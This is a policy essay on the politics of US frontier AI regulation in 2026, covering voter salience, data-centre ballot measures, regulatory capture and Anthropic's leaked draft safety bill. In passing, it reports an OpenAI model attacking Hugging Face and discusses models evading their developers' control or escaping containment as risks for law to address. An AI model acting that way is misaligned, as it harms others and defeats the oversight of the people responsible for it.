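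### What do the allies want?

The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws included people who agreed about little else.

| Ally | Main aims | What it contributes | Where it parts from advocates of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | Safer chatbots, and the right to sue over harm | Personal testimony that legislators find hard to ignore | Product rules could satisfy them without limits on training |
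| Unions | Protection of jobs, and of performers' voices and likenesses | Members, money and influence with Democrats | A safe AI that replaces workers is still a threat to them |
| Governors and state attorneys general | Power to make and enforce their own laws | Legal authority, and influence in both parties | They may resist a federal licensing system that overrides state law |
| Religious and populist conservatives | Protection of families and workers from large technology companies | Access to Republicans | Many distrust federal agencies and international agreements |
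| Opponents of data centres | Lower electricity bills, and no data centre nearby | Local votes | Building the data centre elsewhere may satisfy them |

Such a coalition is better at blocking a bill than at passing one. Every member could oppose the moratorium for its own reasons, but passing a law requires a majority to agree on one text. The industry and its allies can also try to divide the coalition by giving some members what they want, as Cruz did in his short-lived deal with Marsha Blackburn.

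Populist conservatives have sometimes supported strong restraints on AI. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require federal testing of advanced models before release. The next month, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the rival factions, pictures Bannon alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. Bannon could help a campaign for a domestic ban but still oppose the treaty with China that some transition plans require.

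Opponents of data centres may affect frontier AI sooner than the other groups. Voters approved more than 30 local restrictions in November, and Goldman Sachs then warned that temporary moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). A delay that large would act as a crude cap on computing power. But companies could build in other states or abroad, or train new models on computing power that now serves customers.

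### Are advocates winning support for strong restraint?

The main commitments range from vague promises to prior approval of models:

| Campaign or bill | What it commits supporters to | Highest rung on the ladder of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action's platform | Safety standards, transparency, accountability, whistleblower protection | Unclear above disclosure |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Published safety plans and incident reports | Disclosure |
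| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and emergency suspension of a model | A power to block a release, in emergencies |
| Anthropic's proposals | Testing, independent evaluation, penalties and a way to slow or block deployment | A power to block a release |
| The bill that Hashim expects in 2027 | Mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models | Licensing |
| Democratic candidates' advertisements | Various promises, including child protection and pauses on data centres | Computing power, indirectly |

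Candidates have often committed to less than the bills would require. One Public First Action advertisement urged New Jersey voters to ask Congressman Josh Gottheimer to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Voting for either a reporting rule or a ban on superintelligence would meet that request. Leading the Future also says it wants guardrails, so calling for them does not distinguish the two sides.

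The advertisements Tech Oversight collected have a similar weakness. Some candidates called for pauses on data centres or warned about the dangers of AI, but they most often linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. A candidate who won by campaigning on electricity prices has promised voters very little about frontier models.

The bills are nevertheless getting stronger. Hashim, writing the morning after the election, thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and so need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, and thought even strict liability for developers might become possible. He also expected AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepared for a Democratic president.

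Hashim's forecast concerns a bill that Congress has not yet passed and that Trump could veto. In California and New York, legislators supported similarly strong provisions and then dropped them late in the legislative process. Prior approval would also burden developers more than anything in SB 53, so they have more reason to fight it. But if Hashim is right, advocates will have won a form of licensing only two years after critics called SB 1047 too strict. None of the bills in the table would impose the caps on computing power or halts to development that several transition plans require.

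### Insider work or a mass movement?

Advocates disagree about how to win these stronger measures. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) describes two approaches: an inside game of building trust with the companies and seeking compromise, and an outside game of public pressure. He thinks both are necessary, but that money and careers draw too many people to the inside game. The largest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and its chief executive left to join Anthropic. Young researchers want mentors at frontier developers, and Douglas has heard people worry about antagonising Anthropic.

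*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) goes further, arguing that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce the companies' profits, so advocates should not expect Anthropic or OpenAI to support it. themayadecline, a senior adviser to the Guardrails Alliance who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, wants a campaign against corporate power like those of unions and the populist left. On this view, laws on lost jobs, denied health care and chatbots in schools are part of the same fight because they all limit the same companies.

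This argument is convincing for the strictest measures. A developer may accept disclosure because it already publishes safety plans, but private persuasion is unlikely to make it accept a halt that would destroy much of the company's value. To impose a halt, legislators would have to believe that defying voters was a greater political risk than opposing the companies.

Insiders can reply that however angry the public is, someone still has to define which models a rule covers and notice when a late amendment makes it useless. Much of this work happens in private, and officials are more likely to listen to experts they already trust. Advisers who boast about their influence may lose it, so outsiders probably underestimate how much advisers achieve. There may also be too little time for a mass movement. If companies automate AI research by 2028, a few employees could make the most important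 safety decisions before Congress passes anything.

Some insiders also hope to help the most responsible developers stay ahead. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between supporters of this strategy and people who want to convince developers to stop advancing AI altogether. The two aims conflict because a rule that slowed every developer would set the leading developer back the most.

Another objection to mass politics is that an angry public might demand badly designed rules. Katja Grace thinks this danger is small (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). In her view, excessive or clumsy regulation would mostly slow AI by accident, which matters far less than failing to stop dangerous AI. She also doubts that a society that paused a valuable technology would forget to restart it. Her argument assumes that clumsy rules would cause delay. A clumsy rule could instead use up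 legislators' willingness to act without slowing frontier training, which would be a more serious mistake.

A mass movement could also turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. Public First tries to prevent this by supporting both parties, but according to Stan, most of the Republicans that either AI network supported in the closest races lost. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), garrison argues that partisan support does little harm to a popular policy. For example, Trump retreated on tariffs after intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular and the criticism was hurting him.

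However, tariffs raise the prices voters pay, while the worst potential harms of AI have not yet happened. Climate change is a less encouraging comparison, because it became a strongly partisan issue in the United States even though most Americans wanted the government to act. A movement that helps Democrats gain seats could still fail to produce a law before 2029 unless they win over some Republican senators and Trump.

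## Does public concern reduce industry influence?

Public concern reduces an industry's influence when politicians expect that concern to change votes. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few treat it as the most important issue when they judge candidates. Anger about data centres has had more direct effects, because residents of dozens of towns could vote on the centres themselves.

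### Why business does better when voters aren't watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Workers often lose their jobs afterwards, so voters have a stake in these rules. But voters rarely follow the subject, and parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of it.

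Managers largely got the rules they wanted in all four countries, though their preferences differed. The heads of large French companies gave up the shareholdings in one another that had protected them, which made takeovers much easier. German, Dutch and Japanese managers mostly kept their takeover defences. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, notes that the outcomes were those favoured by business leaders, not by elected officials or mass parties.

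Culpepper contrasted takeovers with executive pay, a subject that angers voters. The same managers had much less control over the rules on pay. Culpepper's main finding, stated in the book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". A politician gains nothing by mastering a subject that voters ignore, and so tends to defer to the managers who understand it. Once voters care, the politician can win votes by opposing those managers.

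Culpepper also distinguished formal rules, which the state makes and enforces, from informal ones, such as private agreements and codes of conduct. Together with salience, this gives four types of politics:

| | Formal rules | Informal rules |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | Partisan contestation: parties compete over a law | Social partner bargaining: employers and unions negotiate while the public watches |
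| Low salience | Bureaucratic network negotiation: officials and interest groups settle the details | Private interest governance: companies mostly make the rules themselves |

Business is strongest when the public pays little attention to an issue and the rules are informal, as with frontier developers' voluntary safety policies. The technical standards for the EU's AI Act are a case of bureaucratic network negotiation. The US Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws came closer to partisan contestation.

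American evidence supports the theory. An essay in American Affairs describes Mark A. Smith's study of well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. According to the essay, this is because voters often notice the issues that unite business. Frontier developers usually ask for narrower things, such as a higher revenue threshold, which voters are less likely to notice.

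### How populism changed the theory

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) asks whether populism has ended quiet politics. Populist politicians attack experts and elites, so a company's expertise and connections can become liabilities. Business is also less united than it used to be. When British banks realised after the financial crisis that the government would impose structural reforms, each fought for its own interests instead of the industry's. A government could divide AI developers in the same way, since Anthropic and OpenAI's president have already funded opposite sides.

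But populists in power make private deals with business too. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while keeping its bargains with the German carmakers on which the country's economic growth depended. Public anger hurt the industry the government could more easily do without. As long as the United States relies on AI companies for investment and military strength, their position is more like the carmakers' than the banks'.

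Culpepper's other worry was the news media, which tell voters what politicians are doing and tell politicians what voters care about. This works only if people see roughly the same news. If one audience hears mostly about chatbots harming children and another about China overtaking American AI, both may care a great deal about AI without pressing politicians for the same policies.

### Do voters care enough about AI?

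Polls about AI measure three things that people often confuse: whether respondents agree with a policy, how worried they are, and how much the issue affects their vote.

In a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University found in September that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

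People in other countries have similar preferences. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety before innovation. But Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. These results are discouraging for transition plans that rely on an agreement between the two countries.

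Worry is common too. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

AI's salience as a political issue is much lower than public concern about it. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that let voters answer in their own words. For *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News instead asked senior congressional staff what they thought voters cared about.

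| Pollster, 2026 | Question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl News, April | Which three issues will matter most to voters? (congressional staff) | 6%, including data centres | Inflation and cost of living, 93% |
| Pew, July | Which one issue should candidates talk about? | Below 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| AP-NORC, October | Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | 35% | Economy, 85% |
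| Gallup, October | Which issues are extremely important to your vote? | 30%, for data-centre construction | Iran, 47% |

The AP-NORC figure is much higher than Pew's because respondents could choose many issues. About a third of Americans therefore take AI into account when they vote, but hardly any put it first. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

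Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, and 64% of them think AI is developing too fast. If one in a hundred of these people switches to the candidate who favours restraint, 1,920 votes move and the margin changes by 1.3 percentage points. If one in ten switches, the margin changes by almost 13 points. Public opinion about AI is the same in both cases, but a politician in a fairly safe seat needs to worry about it only in the second.

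The Punchbowl figure may matter most, because politicians respond to what they believe voters care about. It is also the oldest figure, and congressional staff would probably rank AI higher now, because they answered before an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July and before candidates had spent months campaigning on data centres.

### Can political messages turn worry into action?

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a control group read nothing.

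The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. The researchers then asked people whether politicians should intervene, and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives each statement's effect relative to that group, in percentage points.

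| Statement | Wanted intervention | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

In Battiston and colleagues' study, the optimistic and balanced statements about AI reduced people's willingness to mobilise, so the study's conclusion that politicising AI has this effect is too broad. The pessimistic statement, which matters most for advocates of restraint, made more people want the government to act but did not make them more willing to mobilise.

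The pessimistic statement also did little to direct the demand for action. All three statements slightly increased support for constraints on large technology companies, by similar amounts. Across the whole experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy preferences.

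Events since 2024 limit how far these results apply. Battiston and colleagues wanted to explain why parties said so little about AI, but by 2026 candidates were attacking technology companies in well over a hundred races. Participants also read an invented speech only once, which is a weak substitute for months of campaigning or a higher electricity bill. The statements were about jobs, so they are little guide to how people would respond to a warning about extinction.

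One of the researchers' explanations still seems right, which is that politicians hesitate because nobody knows who will win or lose from AI. People who live near a proposed data centre have a much clearer idea of who will win or lose from it.

### The revolt against data centres

On 3 November 2026, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns, including Granville and Urbana, banned data centres outright, while others, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

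Many of the votes were lopsided. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, names five Ohio communities where the measures won about 70% or more. Towns where nobody objects to data centres are unlikely to hold a vote on them, so the 41 places do not represent the country. But Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

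Olson's theory helps explain why these residents organised when the wider public has not. The burdens fall on a small group who know they will bear them. A ballot measure also lets them vote on data centres alone, without having to weigh the issue against abortion or immigration.

Voters' reasons for opposing data centers were mostly local and had little to do with the capabilities of AI models. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concern about local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution.

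Public anger over data centres has already spread from town planning to state and federal elections. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. In Georgia, where the effect of data centres on electricity bills had become a major issue, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in data-centre construction.

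It is much less certain that public opposition will spread from data centres to frontier models, which have no neighbours to object to them. "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address", Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac told EconoTimes. A company that pays for its own power supply, uses less water and builds further from houses may satisfy many opponents and still train the same model.

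Fear of losing jobs supports the case for restraint more directly, because slower progress could delay the losses. AP-NORC found that Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. But the two aims can require very different laws. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. Requiring a licence to train frontier models might not help him. A rule requiring human drivers could protect his job, but it would not address superintelligence.

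The backlash does make politicians more willing to listen to advocates of restraint. A politician who has won an election by opposing a technology company's data centre has less reason to fear the company's lobbyists, even if the campaign never mentioned frontier models.

### Is more attention always better for restraint?

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht argues that advocates should be wary of making AI a major political issue. AI's effects are hard to trace, so once the public pays attention, people may blame it for any rise in unemployment, whatever the cause. Politicians will also fit AI into their existing agendas. Senator Bernie Sanders has spent decades fighting corporations, so he treats AI as another corporate threat, while Josh Hawley treats it as part of his fight with large technology companies. Whether an AI bill passes may then depend on inflation or on what voters think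 of Sanders.

This does the most harm to policies that have to be precise. Leicht thinks frontier safety policy is one of these, because a badly designed rule could make developers keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less control over them. He calls a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". He would rather have companies and safety advocates agree on frontier rules before most voters are paying attention. He admits that this delays the public's say, but thinks elected representatives should first have a chance to produce something for voters to judge.

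Leicht does not want every issue kept out of public view. He accepts that large-scale redistribution would need public pressure, and that strong public attention is effective at stopping measures such as the moratorium.

So far, voters have not divided along party lines as much as Leicht fears. In July, 51% of Americans told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI, by far the highest share for any of the 12 policy areas surveyed. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that people's left-right position did not affect their preferences about AI regulation. This could change quickly, because Democrats have just won an election in which many of them campaigned against data centres.

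The opposing view is that only public attention can defeat a concentrated interest. Culpepper's research implies that companies do best when experts negotiate in private. Leicht replies that AI safety advocates, unlike the poorly funded groups that once fought the tobacco industry, have money, good policy ideas and access to officials. The advocates had many of these advantages in California in 2025, yet legislators removed the audits from SB 53 shortly before it passed.

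Leicht's proposal also depends on the public more than it first appears. He tells companies to compromise because angry voters will otherwise demand something worse, but companies will believe this only if somebody is able and willing to make voters angry. The threat might persuade companies to accept disclosure rules, but probably not licensing or a halt. Leicht is more persuasive about what a law should contain than about how to pass it, since advocates need a workable bill ready when the public starts paying attention.

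### How business can win after a loud vote

Voters' attention usually fades once a law has passed, but many of the decisions that determine its effect come later. Companies then return to the conditions in which Culpepper found them strongest, when the public is paying little attention. They have four main opportunities to influence these later decisions.

Voters may know that a law restricts dangerous AI without knowing its definitions, which legislators and officials can later change through amendments and regulations. Wording can matter a lot, as it does in Ohio's local bans on data centres. If a ban on those above 25 megawatts does not say how to count neighbouring buildings, a company could try to build several 24-megawatt ones side by side.

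A law might require a developer to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, but somebody has to decide which tests show that the developer has done so. Governments often leave such standards to expert committees. Culpepper points out that companies appoint many of the experts, or employ them as managers, which biases the results towards business. The public is unlikely to notice unless companies disagree with each other.

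An agency needs money and skilled staff to examine frontier models. A legislature can leave the law intact but refuse to pay for enough evaluators, which attracts much less attention than repeal. The EU's AI Office already faces this risk.

Officials who enforce the rules decide which companies to investigate, whether to accept a promise of better behaviour and how large a fine to seek. Voters can object to a bad settlement if they hear about it, but they have no opportunity to object when officials never open an investigation.

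Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose companies persuade officials to give up a fifth of a law's remaining effect at each of the four. The share left at the end is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

The law has lost more than half its effect, although no single change was large enough to make the news.

A local ballot measure on data centres is less exposed to industry influence than a law on frontier models. Residents can see without specialist help whether a company has started building. But if a developer skips a safety test, outsiders may not find out until the model causes harm. A serious incident would bring back voters' attention, but it might be the harm the law was meant to prevent.

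## When AI companies ask for regulation, whom does it serve?

Some AI companies ask governments to regulate them. Critics suspect that these companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which is the kind of capture Stigler described and the opposite of corrosive capture. Safety rules can protect established companies in this way. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers best known for requesting strict rules, have both at times supported weaker ones once a specific bill was proposed.

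### How safety rules can protect large companies

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose testing, security staff and lawyers cost every frontier developer $20 million a year.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of the rule | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |
| $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| $40 million | $20 million | 50% |

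The smallest developer will probably close. Suppose that it and others like it had $100 million in sales, and that the largest developer gains $60 million of those sales at a 50% profit margin. The largest developer then makes $30 million from a rule that costs it $20 million, so it has a selfish reason to support the rule even if the rule does nothing for safety.

Exempting small companies, as SB 53 largely does, removes that reason, because the rivals stay in business. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. But an exemption gives a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there. A company that grew from $495 million to $505 million would add $10 million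 in sales and $20 million in costs.

The calculation also changes for stricter forms of restraint. If a regulator delays a new model by three months and the developer loses $1 billion in profit, business taken from small rivals will not make up for the loss. Large developers gain most from rules that cost them little, so their support for such rules is weak evidence of how much restraint they would accept.

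A company can also ask for a law that requires what it already does. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Anthropic pointed to its own safety policy and published model reports when it endorsed the bill. The law therefore added little to Anthropic's costs, while a competitor without such a policy would have to write one.

Licences and restrictions on open-weight models can exclude competitors more directly. Licences let officials decide who may enter the market, which is what Stigler thought industries wanted most. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Ball points out that its developer often cannot monitor how people use it and that users can remove its safeguards with very little computing power. A law that required monitoring could therefore amount to a ban on open release. Such a ban would remove free competitors to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but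 the main safety argument for restricting a dangerous open model is also that it cannot be monitored or controlled.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described this mixture of motives in 1983. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. Because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, the bootleggers could profit without arguing for them in public.

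The bootleggers' influence often shows in the form a rule takes. In the 1970s, American environmentalists wanted coal power stations to emit less sulphur. The cheapest way to do this was often to burn low-sulphur coal from the western states, which threatened mines in the east. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required new power stations to install equipment that removed sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. This gave environmentalists a strict rule while letting the eastern mines keep their customers.

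The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported limits on alcohol sales for moral reasons. Marc Andreessen used the same comparison in a 2023 essay and likened the chief executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from those limits. But opponents of AI regulation like Andreessen also include both people who act on principle and people who stand to profit.

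| | Supporters of stricter AI rules | Opponents of stricter AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasons | People who fear a catastrophe, parents of children harmed by chatbots | Believers in open research, people who fear state control or want faster medical progress |
| Financial reasons | Developers that can easily afford to comply, companies that sell evaluations | Developers that want to avoid the cost, investors in AI start-ups, chip makers |

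Andreessen could belong in either row of the right-hand column, since he may sincerely believe that AI will save lives and his firm invests in AI start-ups. Anthropic's leaders may likewise both fear a catastrophe and expect to cope with regulation better than their competitors. Yandle's theory helps explain why some coalitions win, but it can't show that a rule is bad, because a rule that makes somebody richer may still be worth having.

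Companies may also want regulation because they cannot trust one another to be careful. Suppose two developers would each prefer to spend three more months testing their models, but only if the other does the same. A binding rule would give both what they want without excluding anyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar benefit in a mathematical model in which a developer makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it. In the model, suitable minimum standards for both act as a commitment, and the resulting AI is safer and performs better than it would without regulation.

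In the same model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make AI less safe, probably because the original developer does less safety work and leaves more of it to the specialist. This is a reason to be suspicious when model developers ask governments to regulate only the uses of AI, since such a rule moves the burden to their customers.

### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Many people suspected that Altman wanted to shut out OpenAI's competitors, but he also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. A licensing scheme that exempted small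 rivals would do little to shut them out.

OpenAI's support for binding rules was already uneven. In 2022 it had urged the EU not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which did not even require a licence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says much of the industry fought this narrow bill "with all their might" after seeming to welcome regulation. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In 2026 OpenAI partly returned to supporting regulation when it proposed writing state laws into federal law, but those laws mostly require disclosure.

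By 2025, Altman had dropped the idea of licensing, even though Chinese developers were giving away models close to the best American ones. If he had wanted licences as a barrier to competition, he should have wanted them more as the competition grew. Supporting them in 2023 may simply have carried little risk, because Congress was unlikely to act. The politics had also changed by 2025, as the Trump administration cared more about beating China than about testing models. Either explanation fits the record better than a long campaign to keep rivals out.

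### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving the government the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and tying fines to a developer's global revenue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". Anthropic faced the opposite accusation after Politico published, on 16 October, a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress.

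Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe how the draft would work:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department. They need no licence and certify themselves.
2. The evaluators periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
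3. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk has 72 hours after completing its assessment to report it to the department.
4. If the department wants to block the model, it must ask a federal court. It has to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
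5. The court decides without deferring to either the department or the evaluator. It must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting at frontier developers. States would keep their child-safety and civil-rights laws.

| | Anthropic's June proposals | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
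|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government and industry set standards for them | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Government may block a significant risk of catastrophe, with safeguards against abuse | Commerce Secretary may temporarily suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Only a federal court may block a model, at Commerce's request |
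| State laws | Override them only with a federal law at least as strong as these proposals | Override new duties in three areas of frontier safety | Override similar laws, and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Bullock, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, warned that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Calvin, now general counsel at Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law.

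Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Any stricter rule would need another act of Congress, even though Anthropic itself expects AI to advance very quickly. But he considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research.

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the text, telling Politico that it represented the company's June proposals and contained "sensible policies". Within days, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

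*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's statement at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as legislation, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped would become law. He said Anthropic would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the role of the courts on the grounds that the power to halt a model is "substantial" and open to abuse. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to revisit them. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit state or federal regulation.

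EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not read the draft legislation. In December, he said that his staff had gone beyond their task by producing a complete document, and that its preemption wording was too broad.

Anthropic has a legitimate reason to want judges involved, because a government that dislikes a company could use a suspension power to punish it. Anthropic had already had to withdraw Fable 5 in June. But Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to suspend a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. That would protect the developer from a long unjustified ban while keeping the model unavailable during the case. A mistake under his approach would lose the developer some weeks of revenue, which is less serious than the deaths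 a mistake could cause under Anthropic's.

The draft would do little to keep competitors out, since unlicensed evaluators would be cheap for everyone. It would mainly protect developers from the government. If Congress passed it in this form, the concern would be corrosive capture rather than a cartel.

### Do safety rules invite capture?

Scholars disagree about which danger is greater. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that the structure of the AI industry and the nature of safety rules create a substantial risk of harmful capture. A few rich companies dominate the field, and regulators need technical knowledge those companies hold. Metcalf looks for ways to reduce the risk and does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

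Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, worry that companies use safety itself to avoid regulation. They argue that a company may use techniques such as encryption or synthetic data to claim that privacy law does not apply to it, and that companies can use safety evaluations and alignment techniques to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The AI Now Institute similarly criticizes the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government's AI Safety Institute in August 2024, which it sees as proof that industry expertise was leading regulation.

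This criticism is strongest where a developer chooses the test, runs it and decides what to publish. It is weaker against evaluations in general, because a regulator also needs evaluations to know which models to restrict. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both depend on outside evaluations but differ mainly in who decides whether an evaluator is good enough.

Ball worries less that technology companies will seek protective rules than that industries threatened by AI will capture a central regulator. He would rather have several private bodies compete to oversee developers. Bullock's objection to cheap audits could apply to this scheme, but Ball would have the government authorise and supervise the private bodies. Anthropic's draft also includes competition between private bodies, but not government supervision of them.

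Ball also thinks rules should apply to companies instead of individual models, because advances in technology soon make model thresholds obsolete. Many thresholds based on computing power, for example, would have missed early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Dickinson is more pessimistic about updating rules. He argues that changing American regulations has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it. But the general law he prefers mostly compensates people after they are injured, which would help little in a catastrophe.

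The evidence so far better supports the fear of weak rules, which most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed shared. None of the American frontier safety laws discussed here requires a licence, and the main duties in California and New York do not apply to smaller developers. Protective capture could become a bigger problem if Congress adopts licensing, because officials would then have valuable licences to grant.

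### A test for companies that ask for rules

A reader can judge a company's request for regulation by asking two questions. Would the rule require the company to do anything for its next model that it does not already do? Does the company support enforcement by someone it neither chooses nor controls?

| Position | Would it bind the next model? | Is there independent enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2023 proposal | Yes, through a licence | Yes, by an agency that could withdraw the licence |
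| OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 | No, since the federal rules it preferred did not exist | No |
| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Slightly, since it already published safety plans | Yes, but fines stop at $1 million |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposals | Yes | Yes, with a power to block models and large fines |
| Anthropic's October 2026 draft | Yes, through outside evaluations | Weak, with self-certified evaluators and a high bar in court |

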